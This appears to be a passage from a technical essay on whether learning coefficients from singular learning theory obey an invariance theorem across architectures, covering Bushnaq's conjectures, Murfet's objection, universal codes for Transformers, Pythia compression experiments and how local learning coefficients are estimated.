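Now change the machine. A second universal machine $V$ can simulate $U$ with a fixed prefix of $c$ bits. The simulation multiplies the memory by a constant and raises the running time from $t$ to order $t\log t$. If $V$ has that much memory and time, and its programs can be $c$ bits longer, then

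$$E_V \le E_{\mu^*} + C_U(\mu^*) + c .$$

The argument also proves a one-sided invariance theorem for the errors themselves, not only for upper bounds on them. A fraction $2^{-c}$ of $V$'s strings start with the prefix, and among them every program of $U$ appears equally often. The average probability that $V$'s programs give to any list of labels is therefore at least $2^{-c}$ times the average for $U$'s programs, so the total error on $V$ is at most $c$ bits more than on $U$ for every list of inputs and labels. The reverse inequality needs a prefix that makes $U$ simulate $V$, and again more time and memory. Because these programs are read without errors, any correct interpreter will do, which was not true for the learning coefficients of noisy codes.

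The size of $c$ is as arbitrary as in Kolmogorov's theorem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reduce $c$ by giving the machine a second tape that holds all the information available to the learner. If an interpreter is on that tape, the prefix only has to specify its location. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can then beat this learner only to the extent that the predictor's code contains information about the data that the tape lacks.

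### The same bound for a network

For an architecture $A$ with a uniform prior over a box of parameters, choose any setting $w^*$ as the reference predictor. Let $W_\varepsilon$ be the set of settings $w$ for which $\log_2 p(y|x,w)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\log_2 p(y|x,w^*)$ for both labels and every possible input. Define $C_A(w^*,\varepsilon)$ as $-\log_2$ of the share of the box that $W_\varepsilon$ fills. This is the number of bits needed to pick out the predictor to precision $\varepsilon$, and Bushnaq uses it where the bound for programs has a length. His bound is

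$$E_A \le E_{w^*} + C_A(w^*,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon .$$

The total error is now $-\log_2$ of an integral over parameters instead of an average over programs. The integrand is never negative, so the integral can only get smaller if we restrict it to $W_\varepsilon$. There, each label's probability is at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times what it is at $w^*$. Hence

$$\int \varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i|x_i,w)\,dw \;\ge\; 2^{-C_A(w^*,\varepsilon)}\;2^{-n\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i|x_i,w^*) .$$

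Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides and averaging over the labels gives the bound.

The bound holds for every $n$, $w^*$ and $\varepsilon$, so we can choose $w^*$ and $\varepsilon$ to make the right side as small as possible. If one weight has to be within about $\varepsilon$ of its reference value, $C_A$ is $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ up to a constant. With a million labels, $C_A + n\varepsilon$ is smallest at $\varepsilon \approx 1.4\times10^{-6}$, where it is about 21 bits.

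The integral on the left appears in the definition of the free energy, so the total error of Bayesian prediction with a network is its free energy, measured in bits. If the inputs are independent draws and the truth is realisable, the expected excess over the unavoidable error grows like $\lambda\log_2 n$. The difference between the total errors of two architectures with different coefficients for the same function then grows without limit. Replacing $\lambda$ by the total error therefore doesn't remove the counterexamples, but it does give bounds that hold at a given number of examples, for inputs of any origin, and for functions that the network can only approximate.

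### The worst input instead of the average

$C_A(w^*,\varepsilon)$ resembles $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon)$, where $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume that defines $\lambda$. But $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of settings whose error is small on average over the training inputs, while $C_A$ requires a close match on every possible input, and to the predictor $w^*$ instead of the truth. We can leave out inputs that we know will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, and this may make $C_A$ smaller.

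The difference can be large. If the earlier model $ax + bx^2$ is used as a classifier and every training input equals 1, then $\lambda = 1/2$. But if other inputs may appear later, $C_A$ counts the bits for both weights.

When $w^*$ gives the true probabilities and the training inputs are among those allowed, $C_A(w^*,\varepsilon)$ must be at least as large as $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon)$, although Bushnaq guesses that it would tend to be smaller. Settings that match $w^*$ within $\varepsilon$ bits on every input also have an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ bits, so $W_\varepsilon$ lies inside the set that $V(\varepsilon)$ measures and its volume is at most $V(\varepsilon)$.

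He also asks whether $C_A$ grows like $\lambda'\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ for some number $\lambda'$ analogous to the learning coefficient. It does, with $\lambda' = 2\lambda$, if there are finitely many inputs, all of which occur in training, and the true probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. The KL error is then within constant factors of the square of the difference in log-probabilities, so $C_A(w^*,\varepsilon)$ behaves like $-\log_2 V(\varepsilon^2)$.

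This makes the bound for networks about twice as large as it needs to be in this case. For the single weight and a million labels, the free energy formula gives about 10 bits, while the bound gives about 21. We can recover the lost factor without assuming independent inputs if the labels come from $w^*$. To do this, we replace $W_\varepsilon$ with the set of settings whose KL error is at most $\varepsilon$ bits at each input. The $-\log_2$ of an average is never more than the average of the $-\log_2$, so the expected excess error is at most $n\varepsilon$ plus the bits needed to pick out this larger set. For the single weight, the total is now about 11 bits.

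### One conjecture for each direction

With these bounds, Bushnaq can state what an invariance theorem between machines and networks would have to say. It has two halves. According to Conjecture 1, a universal machine can do nearly as well as a network:

$$E_U \le E_{w^*} + C_A(w^*,\varepsilon) + C_U(A) + n(\varepsilon + \varepsilon') .$$

Here $C_U(A)$ is the length of a program that runs the architecture to precision $\varepsilon'$. Conjecture 2 makes the reverse statement, that a network can do nearly as well as a universal machine:

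$$E_A \le E_{\mu^*} + C_U(\mu^*) + C_A(U,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon ,$$

where $C_A(U,\varepsilon)$ is the number of bits needed to make the network simulate $U$ to precision $\varepsilon$. Both statements presuppose enough time and memory for the simulation. If both were true, replacing programs with a network would change a Bayesian learner hardly more than replacing one programming language with another. The remaining difference is the terms in $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$, which don't occur between two machines.

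Bushnaq thinks something like Conjecture 1 is true. If the weights have finite precision, the proof is almost as short as Kolmogorov's. It uses a prefix that makes $U$ run the architecture with weights read from the bits that follow. Among the strings with this prefix, every setting of the weights appears equally often. Apart from rounding in the outputs, the total error on $U$ therefore exceeds the network's by at most the length of the prefix.

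For real-valued weights, Troiani and Murfet have since come close to a proof. Their machine doesn't need the data or the number of examples in advance. It divides the parameter space into small cubes and picks one at random according to the prior. At step $t$, it keeps subdividing the current cube and picking a smaller one until moving within the cube can change the log-probability of an example by at most $1/t^2$. Then it draws the next output using the parameters at the cube's centre. Since $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the probability that the machine produces any given sequence is within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6} \approx 5.2$ of its probability under the Bayesian model, or about 2.4 bits, however long the sequence is.

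A universal machine needs only a fixed prefix to run this sampler, so the total error of Solomonoff's predictor, which has no limits on time or memory, is at most a constant above that of the Bayesian model. This constant replaces Conjecture 1's term $n(\varepsilon+\varepsilon')$, which grows with $n$ at any fixed precision, because the sampler becomes more precise as it runs. When Watanabe's conditions hold, $\lambda\log n$ is therefore also an upper bound on the leading part of the predictor's excess error. The theorem applies to sequences without separate inputs. It assumes that the model is computable, that its probabilities stay above some positive number, and that they change at a bounded rate as the weights change. Conjecture 1 as Bushnaq states it, with limits on time and memory, is still open.

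### Why unused weights get in the way

Bushnaq thinks Conjecture 2 does not hold for every architecture. A family of polynomials counts as an architecture under his definition, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs. At first he expected the conjecture to hold for every architecture that can simulate a time- and memory-limited universal machine. Recurrent networks can do this, and so can Transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back. But when he tried to prove it for such Transformers, he kept getting a factor above 1 in front of $C_U(\mu^*)$.

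The trouble comes from storing the program in the weights. When a program is one bit shorter, twice as many strings begin with it, because the machine ignores whatever follows. To match this, each program bit stored in a network would have to halve the parameter volume, and the weights that store nothing would have to be completely free. Suppose each program bit has its own ReLU unit. A very negative bias switches off a unit that the program doesn't need, and most of the unit's other weights can then vary. But they can't become large enough to outweigh the bias, and the bias is also constrained. Bushnaq says this isn't enough freedom, though he would accept an inefficient way to store programs if the leftover weights were completely free.

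His earlier proof sketch gives an idea of how large the factor can be. It treats a Transformer whose weights have $b$ bits each, and whose residual stream, the list of numbers passed from layer to layer, has width $h$. If the simulator occupies $r$ weights, the bound in bits is

$$E_A \le E_\mu + b\,r + b\,\frac{5h+9}{2}\,C_U(\mu) + \text{constant} .$$

With $h = 1{,}000$ and 16-bit weights, each program bit adds about 40,000 bits to the bound, so a 1,000-bit program adds about 40 million. Guessing gives a loss of one bit per label, so the bound is useful only when there are more than 40 million labels. Bushnaq called this way of storing programs inefficient and hoped to reduce the number of weights per program bit from $(5h+9)/2$ to 1, but he had no proof. In December 2025 he marked the faulty sketch as superseded, so these figures illustrate the difficulty but don't establish any bound.

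For an artificial architecture, the factor is exactly 1. It has $T$ weights with uniform priors on $[-1,1]$, and the $j$th program bit is 1 if the $j$th weight is positive and 0 otherwise. The architecture outputs whatever $U$ outputs on that program. Each program then occupies the same volume, weights whose bits $U$ does not read do not affect the output, and the network's total error equals $U$'s on all data. Both conjectures therefore hold with no translation overhead.

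But $\lambda$ is zero for every function that this architecture realises, because a correct program of $C$ bits occupies a volume of at least $2^{-C}$ however small the tolerance is. (Watanabe's theory, in which $\lambda$ is positive, excludes this architecture because the network's output jumps when a weight changes sign.) A ten-bit program and a million-bit program therefore have the same $\lambda$, although their total prediction errors differ greatly. So an invariance theorem for prediction error can hold even where the learning coefficient is the same for every function. Gradient descent couldn't train this network, because small changes to its weights almost never change its output.

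### Murfet's objection

Daniel Murfet raised a more basic objection in the comments on Bushnaq's sketch. If a Bayesian learner gives the truth a prior weight of $\pi$, its total excess error is at most $\log_2(1/\pi)$, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. This bound depends on program length only if we choose the weights to be $2^{-|p|}$. It holds for Bayesian learners in general, so it doesn't by itself establish a connection to program length when the hypotheses are networks.

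With continuous parameters, the excess error keeps growing. For a regular model with $d$ parameters, prior density $\varphi$ and true setting $w_0$, it is at most about

$$\log\frac{1}{\varphi(w_0)} + \frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac12\log\det J$$

nats, where $\pi$ is now the usual constant and the matrix $J$ measures how sharply an example distinguishes nearby parameter settings. The prior affects only the first term, which doesn't depend on $n$. In a singular model $\lambda$ replaces $d/2$, and it depends on the truth. So if program length enters through the prior, it contributes a constant, while $\lambda\log n$ grows and eventually dominates. For example, a prior penalty of 1,000 bits is smaller than the growing term for a function with $\lambda = 50$ once there are more than about a million examples. Murfet concluded that program length is central to Solomonoff's theory only because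 that theory uses a countable set of hypotheses.

Bushnaq replied that the prior doesn't have to include program length explicitly. If some layers of a Transformer simulate a universal machine and others store its program, a shorter program leaves more weights free, so the architecture makes a uniform prior over weights favour short programs. In his sketch, program length is multiplied by $b$, the number of bits per weight, which becomes infinite for real-valued weights. He expected $\frac12\log n$ to replace $b$ in that limit, so the effect would grow with $n$, and program length would appear where the free energy formula has $\lambda$.

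How the network stores the program determines whether program length multiplies $\log n$ or only affects the constant term. If each program bit requires several weights to have particular values, those weights must become more precise as the data accumulate, and the penalty grows with $\log n$, as Bushnaq expected. If the network uses only the signs of its weights, the uniform prior still favours short programs, but the penalty is constant in $n$, as in Murfet's account. We can't tell which case holds from the argument about priors alone.

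Murfet and Bushnaq came to agree that the construction could at best give an upper bound on $\lambda$. A network may be able to compute a function more simply than by simulating a machine that runs a program for it, just as the shortest program on one machine rarely contains an interpreter for another. Bushnaq expected the upper bound to be program length times a constant of at least $\frac12$, plus a term for the simulator.

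Murfet also doubted that the local coefficient at a stored program would match the program's length, since a program that corrects errors can have a lower coefficient than one would expect from its number of bits. Bushnaq was considering using error correction to improve his bound but didn't know whether it would work. He accepted that if it did, $\lambda$ would fall below program length, because a single real-valued weight can store any number of bits.

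### Weights with finite precision

Real computers store weights with a limited number of bits, and this changes the form of the theorem. Let each weight take one of $2^b$ equally likely values. Suppose that architecture $B$ turns into $A$ when $r$ of its weights have particular values, and that any other extra weights then have no effect at all. A fraction $2^{-br}$ of $B$'s settings behave like $A$, so

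$$E_B \le E_A + br .$$

The inequality holds for every list of inputs and labels, and the constant depends on neither the function nor the number of examples. This is the one-sided form of Kolmogorov's theorem. With real-valued weights, this form holds only when $r = 0$. If the members of two growing families contain each other in this way, with the same $r$ throughout, the lowest total errors over all sizes differ by at most $br$ bits on any data. As before, the condition that is difficult to meet is that the extra weights have no effect, whatever their values.

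For 20 constrained weights of 16 bits, the constant is 320 bits. With real-valued weights, the corresponding term, $10\log_2 n$, reaches 320 bits at about 4 billion examples. With $b$-bit weights, the two are equal at $n = 2^{2b}$, which is about 65,000 for 8-bit weights. Beyond that point the network can't become more precise, and the penalty stops growing.

Murfet similarly argued that a posterior over finite-precision weights reflects their discreteness only when there are enough data to distinguish neighbouring values. With far fewer examples, the posterior behaves as if the weights were continuous, just as a differential equation can describe sound in a solid made of atoms. So $\lambda$ can still describe how the error grows over a long range of sample sizes, even though a discrete set of weights strictly has no learning coefficient.

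Within that range, each halving of the error takes about $\lambda$ more bits. This was the only relation Murfet knew of between a network's learning coefficient and its description length. The count leaves out the bits needed to find the first weights. It also measures description length within one architecture, which is again only an upper bound on the length of the shortest program.

Musat doubts that weight priors match program priors, based on an analysis of finite-precision networks of unlimited size. He draws all the weights of a looped Transformer independently from one distribution and lets the network grow. If the expected number of nonzero weights goes to infinity, the probability that the weight norm stays below any fixed limit goes to zero. If the expected number converges to a finite $\mu$, almost no networks ever print anything. To print a symbol, a network needs a coordinate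 with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight to the output. Among $d$ weights, the probability that such a pair exists is at most about $\mu^2/d$, or 0.1% for an expected thousand nonzero weights among a billion.

This doesn't refute Conjecture 2. A uniform prior belongs to the first case, where the norm becomes large, but a network with a large norm can still compute a simple function if most of its weights are inert. Musat leaves open which functions such priors favour. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wide feedforward network's parameter space, and they note that narrow networks are related to small circuits. In September 2026 they still considered it an open question whether this bias extends to all short programs.

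## Do description lengths for Transformers behave better, and what do measurements show?

A uniform prior over weights may not favour short programs, but we can choose a prior that does. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) construct such priors for Transformers and prove that the resulting description lengths satisfy a close analogue of Kolmogorov's invariance theorem.

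### A code that is universal by design

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both know a list of inputs $X$, and the sender wants to transmit the labels $Y$ with a two-part code. If the first part names a hypothesis $h$, such as a setting of a network's weights at finite precision, and $\alpha$ is the prior over hypotheses, the total length is

$$-\log_2\alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y|X,h)$$

bits. Let $L_M(Y|X)$ be the smallest total that the code $M$ allows. Shaw and colleagues call $M$ universal if for every other two-part code $M'$ there is a constant $c$ such that $L_M(Y|X) \le L_{M'}(Y|X) + c$ for every data set. Any two universal codes therefore differ by at most a constant on all data. One example uses programs as hypotheses and gives a program $z$ the prior weight $2^{-|z|}$. It is universal because a program can contain a decoder for any other code, just as it can contain an interpreter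 for another machine.

No single Transformer can support a universal code, because its layers limit computing time and its context window limits memory. The definition for Transformers therefore concerns a family of codes $M_R$, one for each limit $R$ of $R_t$ steps and $R_s$ tape squares. The family is asymptotically optimal if

$$L_{M_R}(Y|X) \le \min_f\left[C_R(f) - \log_2 p(Y|X,f)\right] + c$$

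for every data set and every $R$. Here $C_R(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$ within the limits on a fixed universal machine, and $c$ depends on neither the data nor $R$. As the limits grow, the right side falls to what a universal code achieves, up to a constant.

To prove that such a family exists, Shaw and colleagues use a compiler that turns symbolic programs into Transformer weights. The compiled network places $R_s$ prompt tokens in front of the input. Each token's embedding has one weight that stores a program bit as $1$ or $-1$. The rest of the network is an interpreter. All layers have the same weights, each layer carries out one step of the Turing machine, and two more layers turn the result into a prediction. Increasing $R_t$ adds layers but no weights. The prior assigns probability $2^{-|z|}$ to the weight setting that encodes a program $z$, and zero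 to every other setting. The shortest description of a function $f$ under this prior is then exactly $C_R(f)$ bits long.

This gives an invariance theorem for minimum code lengths. If some family of recurrent networks also had an asymptotically optimal code, its minimum lengths would match those of Transformers in the limit of large resources, to within a constant that doesn't depend on the data. At a given size the lengths could still differ greatly, because a function with a short but slow program may need a much longer program when resources are tightly limited.

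A second theorem uses a less artificial prior. Groups of weights share a mixture of normal distributions, and training can adjust the centres and widths of these distributions. The code transmits a distribution over weight settings instead of a single setting, and its length is the KL divergence of that distribution from the prior. For the program weights, the prior puts half its mass very close to $1$ and half very close to $-1$, so fixing one of them takes one bit. A weight that the interpreter never reads can keep its prior distribution, which adds nothing to the code length. Bushnaq could not give the unused weights this freedom in his second conjecture.

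Shaw and colleagues derive larger bounds for more ordinary codes. The bound is $|z| + \log_2 R_s$ bits plus a constant if the weights take only a few values, the layers share weights, and the sender can cut the prompt to the length of the program. With a plain normal or uniform prior, the program's share of the bound grows by a constant factor. If the prompt always has its full length, the bound is proportional to $R_s$ even for a tiny program, because a two-part code has to specify every weight, used or not. Averaging over weight settings, as the free energy does, means the unread weights again add no length. Storing the program in the feedforward layers instead of the prompt gives a bound that grows like $|z|^2$.

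### Why λ does not inherit the theorem

Under the first prior, a function with program $z$ has probability at least $2^{-|z|}$ of being computed exactly, so $\lambda = 0$ for every function the codes cover, as in the architecture that uses only the signs of its weights.

If we spread the prior out into a smooth, positive density, $\lambda$ can become positive, but the choice of density then affects only the constant term, as in Murfet's objection. So the choice of prior, which makes the code universal, does not affect $\lambda$.

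A program bit also takes more bits to encode under a smooth prior if the network needs a precise value. Under a standard normal prior, a weight that has to lie within 0.001 of $1$ takes about 11 bits instead of one, and another bit each time that range halves. Also, the compiled networks match their programs exactly only as certain attention weights go to infinity, which Watanabe's theory doesn't allow.

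### Short solutions that training misses

Shaw and colleagues tested the mixture prior on parity. They trained on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits and tested on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The Transformers had 42 layers, two attention heads and 20 prompt tokens. They trained one network from random weights to minimise only prediction loss. They trained two others to minimise the full description length, one from random weights and one from weights that the compiler had set to a known solution.

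| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks got every training string right. But sending the labels one by one takes only 100,000 bits, so the second network's description is 28 times as long as the data it is supposed to compress. The compiled solution is more than 3,000 times shorter. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent shortened the weights' description only to 2.4 million bits, and the network no longer fitted the training data.

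The same thing happened with a network of 16 hidden units that had to copy four bits. The best run starting from random weights reached a total of 337 bits, compared with 99 bits for weights set by hand. In the random runs, the mixture prior had collapsed into a single broad hump, whereas the short solution needs several narrow ones.

So the objective favours a solution that generalises, but the optimisers fail to find it. However, the compiled parity network keeps a running parity bit in its attention and feedforward layers and doesn't use the prompt, so it doesn't test the universal construction. We can also infer little from an invariance theorem for minimum lengths about the lengths that trained networks reach.

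### A code length from parameter volume

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Einar Urdshals and colleagues instead let the architecture determine the code. They take a finite grid of distributions such that every distribution the architecture can produce is within a KL error of $\varepsilon$ of some grid point. The code for a grid point has length $-\log V$, where $V$ is the share of the parameter region whose settings produce distributions within $\varepsilon$ of it. Distributions that occupy more of the parameter region therefore get shorter codes.

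A finer grid makes the names longer, and a coarser one adds about $n\varepsilon$ to the length of the encoded data. The best compromise is an $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/n$. The mismatch then costs only a bounded amount, and the name takes

$$\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

nats plus a bounded term. This is the sense in which $\lambda$ is a code length for singular models. The proof assumes independent data, finitely many possible outcomes, probabilities that stay above some positive number, and a true distribution that the architecture realises.

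The code lengths for two architectures differ by about $(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)\log n$, so these codes are not universal. If a program can compute both architectures, then $\lambda_A\log n$ and $\lambda_B\log n$ are only upper bounds on the excess length of a universal code, up to terms of order $\log\log n$. Similar bounds hold for the total error of Solomonoff's predictor.

### Compressing the Pythia models

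The next step is from this idealised code to compression as engineers practise it. Suppose we round each of a network's $d$ weights to an evenly spaced grid and allow the loss to rise by $\varepsilon$. If a grid cell may have at most the volume of the acceptable region, each weight needs about

$$\frac\lambda d\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

bits. Urdshals and colleagues offer this as an informal argument, and it can fail. Let the loss be $w_1^2$ and let $w_2$ be inert. The formula gives $\frac14\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per weight, but $w_1$ needs twice that, and a grid with equal spacing can't economise on $w_2$ to make up for it.

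Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on nine sizes of Pythia, a suite of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. At checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, they estimated the local learning coefficient and looked for the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the rise in loss to 0.5.

Within each model, checkpoints with higher estimates needed finer grids. Straight lines fitted this relation with $R^2$ of at least 0.98, though the fits left out some checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate and the number of grid intervals both mostly rise during training. Plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives similar curves, so many other quantities that grow steadily with training might have fitted about as well.

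Another problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds. For $\lambda = 300$, a billion weights and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives $3\times10^{-7}$ bits per weight, while even a grid with two values needs one bit. Nearly all the bits must therefore come from constants that the formula omits. The formula also concerns the logarithm of the number of intervals, whereas the straight lines fit the number itself.

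Other ways of compressing the models gave rougher agreement:

| Method | Relation to the estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of the grid set by the largest weight | Same direction, worse straight-line fits |
| Replacing weight matrices by low-rank products | Mostly the expected direction, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance for noise mostly falls as the estimate rises |
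| Noise of equal size on all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Too irregular to compare |

The nine Pythia sizes share one design, but a larger model predicts text better than a smaller one, so they compute different functions and don't provide a test of invariance. A difference between their coefficients could come from the function, the size or the estimator. The experiment does support a link between the estimates and how much precision a given model's weights need. Comparing architectures would require networks that compute the same function.

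### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

No one can compute the volume around a trained network of this size directly. The usual method, from Lau and colleagues, draws random settings $w$ near the trained setting $w^*$ with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\right),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the data. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

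$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb E[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the samples prefer a low loss, and $\gamma$ keeps them near $w^*$. To see why this works, take a direction in which the loss rises like $\frac12hx^2$. A short calculation shows that it adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. This is close to the correct $\frac12$ if the curvature $h$ is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and close to zero if it is well below. In the Pythia experiments $n\beta$ was 30 and $\gamma$ was 300, so the dividing line was at $h = 10$. A direction with $h = 0.1$ would add only 0.005, although by the definition of $\lambda$ it counts as much as any other curved direction. This may be one reason why models with billions of parameters get estimates in the hundreds.

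The samples were also far from the small-error limit. With $n\beta = 30$ and the loss averaged per token, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks were on average 3.3 nats per token worse than the trained one, more than six times the tolerance in the compression test. The theoretically recommended setting is $\beta = 1/\log n$, but Urdshals and colleagues found the sampling unstable there.

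The choice of $\gamma$ varies widely between studies. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses $\gamma = 10{,}000$, while Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, uses values from 1 to 5. Even the same $\gamma$ would affect two architectures differently, because the penalty depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function and its $\lambda$ unchanged, but the sampler then explores a different neighbourhood.

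The sampler, a version of Langevin dynamics, also adds error. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes its estimates as likely to be biased by an amount that depends on the step size. For Pythia, the step size had to shrink from $10^{-3}$ for the smallest model to $3\times10^{-6}$ for the largest, and the models with a billion parameters or more got half as many steps. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only different stages of training of one model, with the same settings throughout.

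Estimation errors can be gauged on models whose learning coefficients are known. Lakkapragada estimated the coefficient of two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. The theoretical coefficient at width $r$ is $100r - \frac12r^2$, and the curve fitted to the estimates was similar in shape but lower, at $87.3r - 0.429r^2$. At full width ($r = 100$), the fitted curve gives about 4,440, which is 11% below the theoretical value of 5,000.

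Estimates for polynomials of degree up to 1,000 fell below half the degree, and were lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. A narrow interval makes the loss almost flat in many directions, which the sampler then misses. Lakkapragada suggests instead that a limited range of inputs makes the model singular, but it can't, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. The 500 data points in each run were also too few to determine a thousand coefficients.

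### One task in more than one architecture

No 2026 study appears to have estimated learning coefficients by sampling for one function in several architectures. The closest, *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026), compares ranks. Lžičař trained two kinds of network on addition modulo $p$, with target probabilities that favour the correct answer without making it certain. One was an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units. The other had a built-in symmetry, so that its output for a candidate answer $y$ to $a+b$ depended only on $y-a-b$ modulo $p$.

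Lžičař then counted the independent ways small changes to the weights could change the predictions. This count is the rank of the derivative of the map from weights to outputs, after removing the shift in the outputs that leaves all probabilities unchanged.

| $p$ | Rank, ordinary network | Rank, symmetric network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4 |
| 7 | 294 | 6 |
| 11 | 1,210 | 10 |

These are exactly $p^2(p-1)$ and $p-1$. The first is the largest rank that the outputs allow, since there are $p^2$ questions and each has $p-1$ independent probabilities. The second is the largest that the symmetry allows. When the rank is maximal, the local learning coefficient at a nearby exact solution is half the rank, so for $p = 11$ the two coefficients are 605 and 5. Their ratio is $p^2$, which grows without limit as $p$ increases.

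This confirms in trained networks what the convolutional filter example showed in theory, that weight sharing can separate two architectures by more than any constant factor. It doesn't show anything about what the networks learned, since untrained networks in Lžičař's control runs for $p = 5$ and $p = 7$ already had the same ranks. The values are also local, so the ordinary network might compute the same function with a lower coefficient at other parameters.

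Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, study the same task in networks that square their hidden units. At a typical solution with $K$ active hidden units, the local coefficient is $K(3p-1)/2$, up to a ceiling. For $p = 11$, each unit adds 16 below that ceiling. The published ceiling assumes data that determine every coefficient of the quadratic functions involved. Modular addition doesn't supply such data, and with only $p^2$ questions and $p$ outputs the ceiling is at most $p^3/2$. Training a wider network can also lead to solutions that use fewer distinct units. Local values can therefore mislead, because the estimate at a trained solution may rise with width even where the coefficient of the function does not.

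Lakkapragada mentions one direct comparison between designs in a footnote, without data. On a regression task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network had a smaller estimated coefficient than a model with one weight per wave. Taken at face value, this means the function is simpler for the more general network. But the estimator underestimates the coefficient by an unknown amount that differs between models, so the result could also be an artefact.

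### A test that could decide the matter

A convincing experiment would start from a teacher function that every student architecture can compute exactly. Using larger and larger students with one teacher would show whether the gap between two families stays bounded as the networks grow. But a uniform bound must also hold for every function, so the experiment needs a series of increasingly complex teachers. The inputs and noise must be the same throughout.

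Training is a poor way to obtain the students because it leaves some error and, as the parity experiment shows, easily misses simple solutions. It is better to translate the teacher into each architecture by hand or with a compiler. The sampler can then start from several such translations, with the spare units switched off in different ways, as well as from trained networks. The smallest local estimate is the best available value for the function. If the estimates are accurate, it is an upper bound, since another parameter setting may have a lower value.

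The estimator needs checking separately in each architecture. Suppose two families had equal coefficients, but the estimates for one were 10% too low. The apparent gap would grow from 10 at $\lambda = 100$ to 100 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$, as if the additive bound had failed. For linear networks, Aoyagi's formula provides exact values, which *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses to choose sampler settings. For attention, *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) considers the two $d\times k$ matrices that determine a head's attention weights. If the teacher's matrices have full rank and the data determine their product, the local coefficient is $(2dk-k^2)/2$. With $d = 64$ and $k = 16$ this is 896, while half the parameter count is 1,024. Where no exact value is available, estimates can be checked against the upper bounds in *Upper Bounds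 for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026).

The comparison itself also needs cases with known answers. Three pairs from earlier sections would serve:

| Teacher | Student families | Known gap in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| The zero function, one input and one output | tanh networks with $H$ hidden units, input weights frozen or trained | $\frac12(H-\sqrt H)$ if $H$ is a perfect square |
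| A function of one input with $N$ breakpoints | One hidden layer of absolute-value or ReLU units, best size of each | At most 1 |
| A hard tanh network with $N$ units and $2N$ breakpoints | Hard tanh or ReLU units, best size of each | At least $N/2$ |

In the first pair, the gap grows from 6 with 16 hidden units to 120 with 256, so even crude estimates should detect the growth. The second pair is much harder because at $N = 100$ an error of a few percent would hide a gap of 1, so the experiment could only show that the gap doesn't grow in proportion to $N$. If the method gave the right answer for all three pairs, it would be worth applying to pairs where the answer is unknown, such as deep ReLU networks and Transformers that compute the same function.

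It would also help to repeat each estimate for a range of values of $s = n\beta$. If we leave out the penalty $\gamma$ and write $F(s)$ for $-\log\int e^{-sK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$, then

$$F(s_2) - F(s_1) = \int_{s_1}^{s_2}\hat\lambda(s)\,\frac{ds}{s}.$$

The estimates therefore add up to the growth in free energy between two sample sizes. If two architectures differ only by a fixed number of bits, as two machines do in Kolmogorov's theorem, the difference between their estimates should shrink towards zero as $s$ grows. If the difference levels off at a positive value, the coefficients differ.

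If the gap kept growing with the teacher's complexity, by more than the errors in the control cases, that would be strong evidence against an additive bound for that pair of families. A flat gap would be weaker evidence for a bound, because a teacher that wasn't tested could still produce a larger gap.
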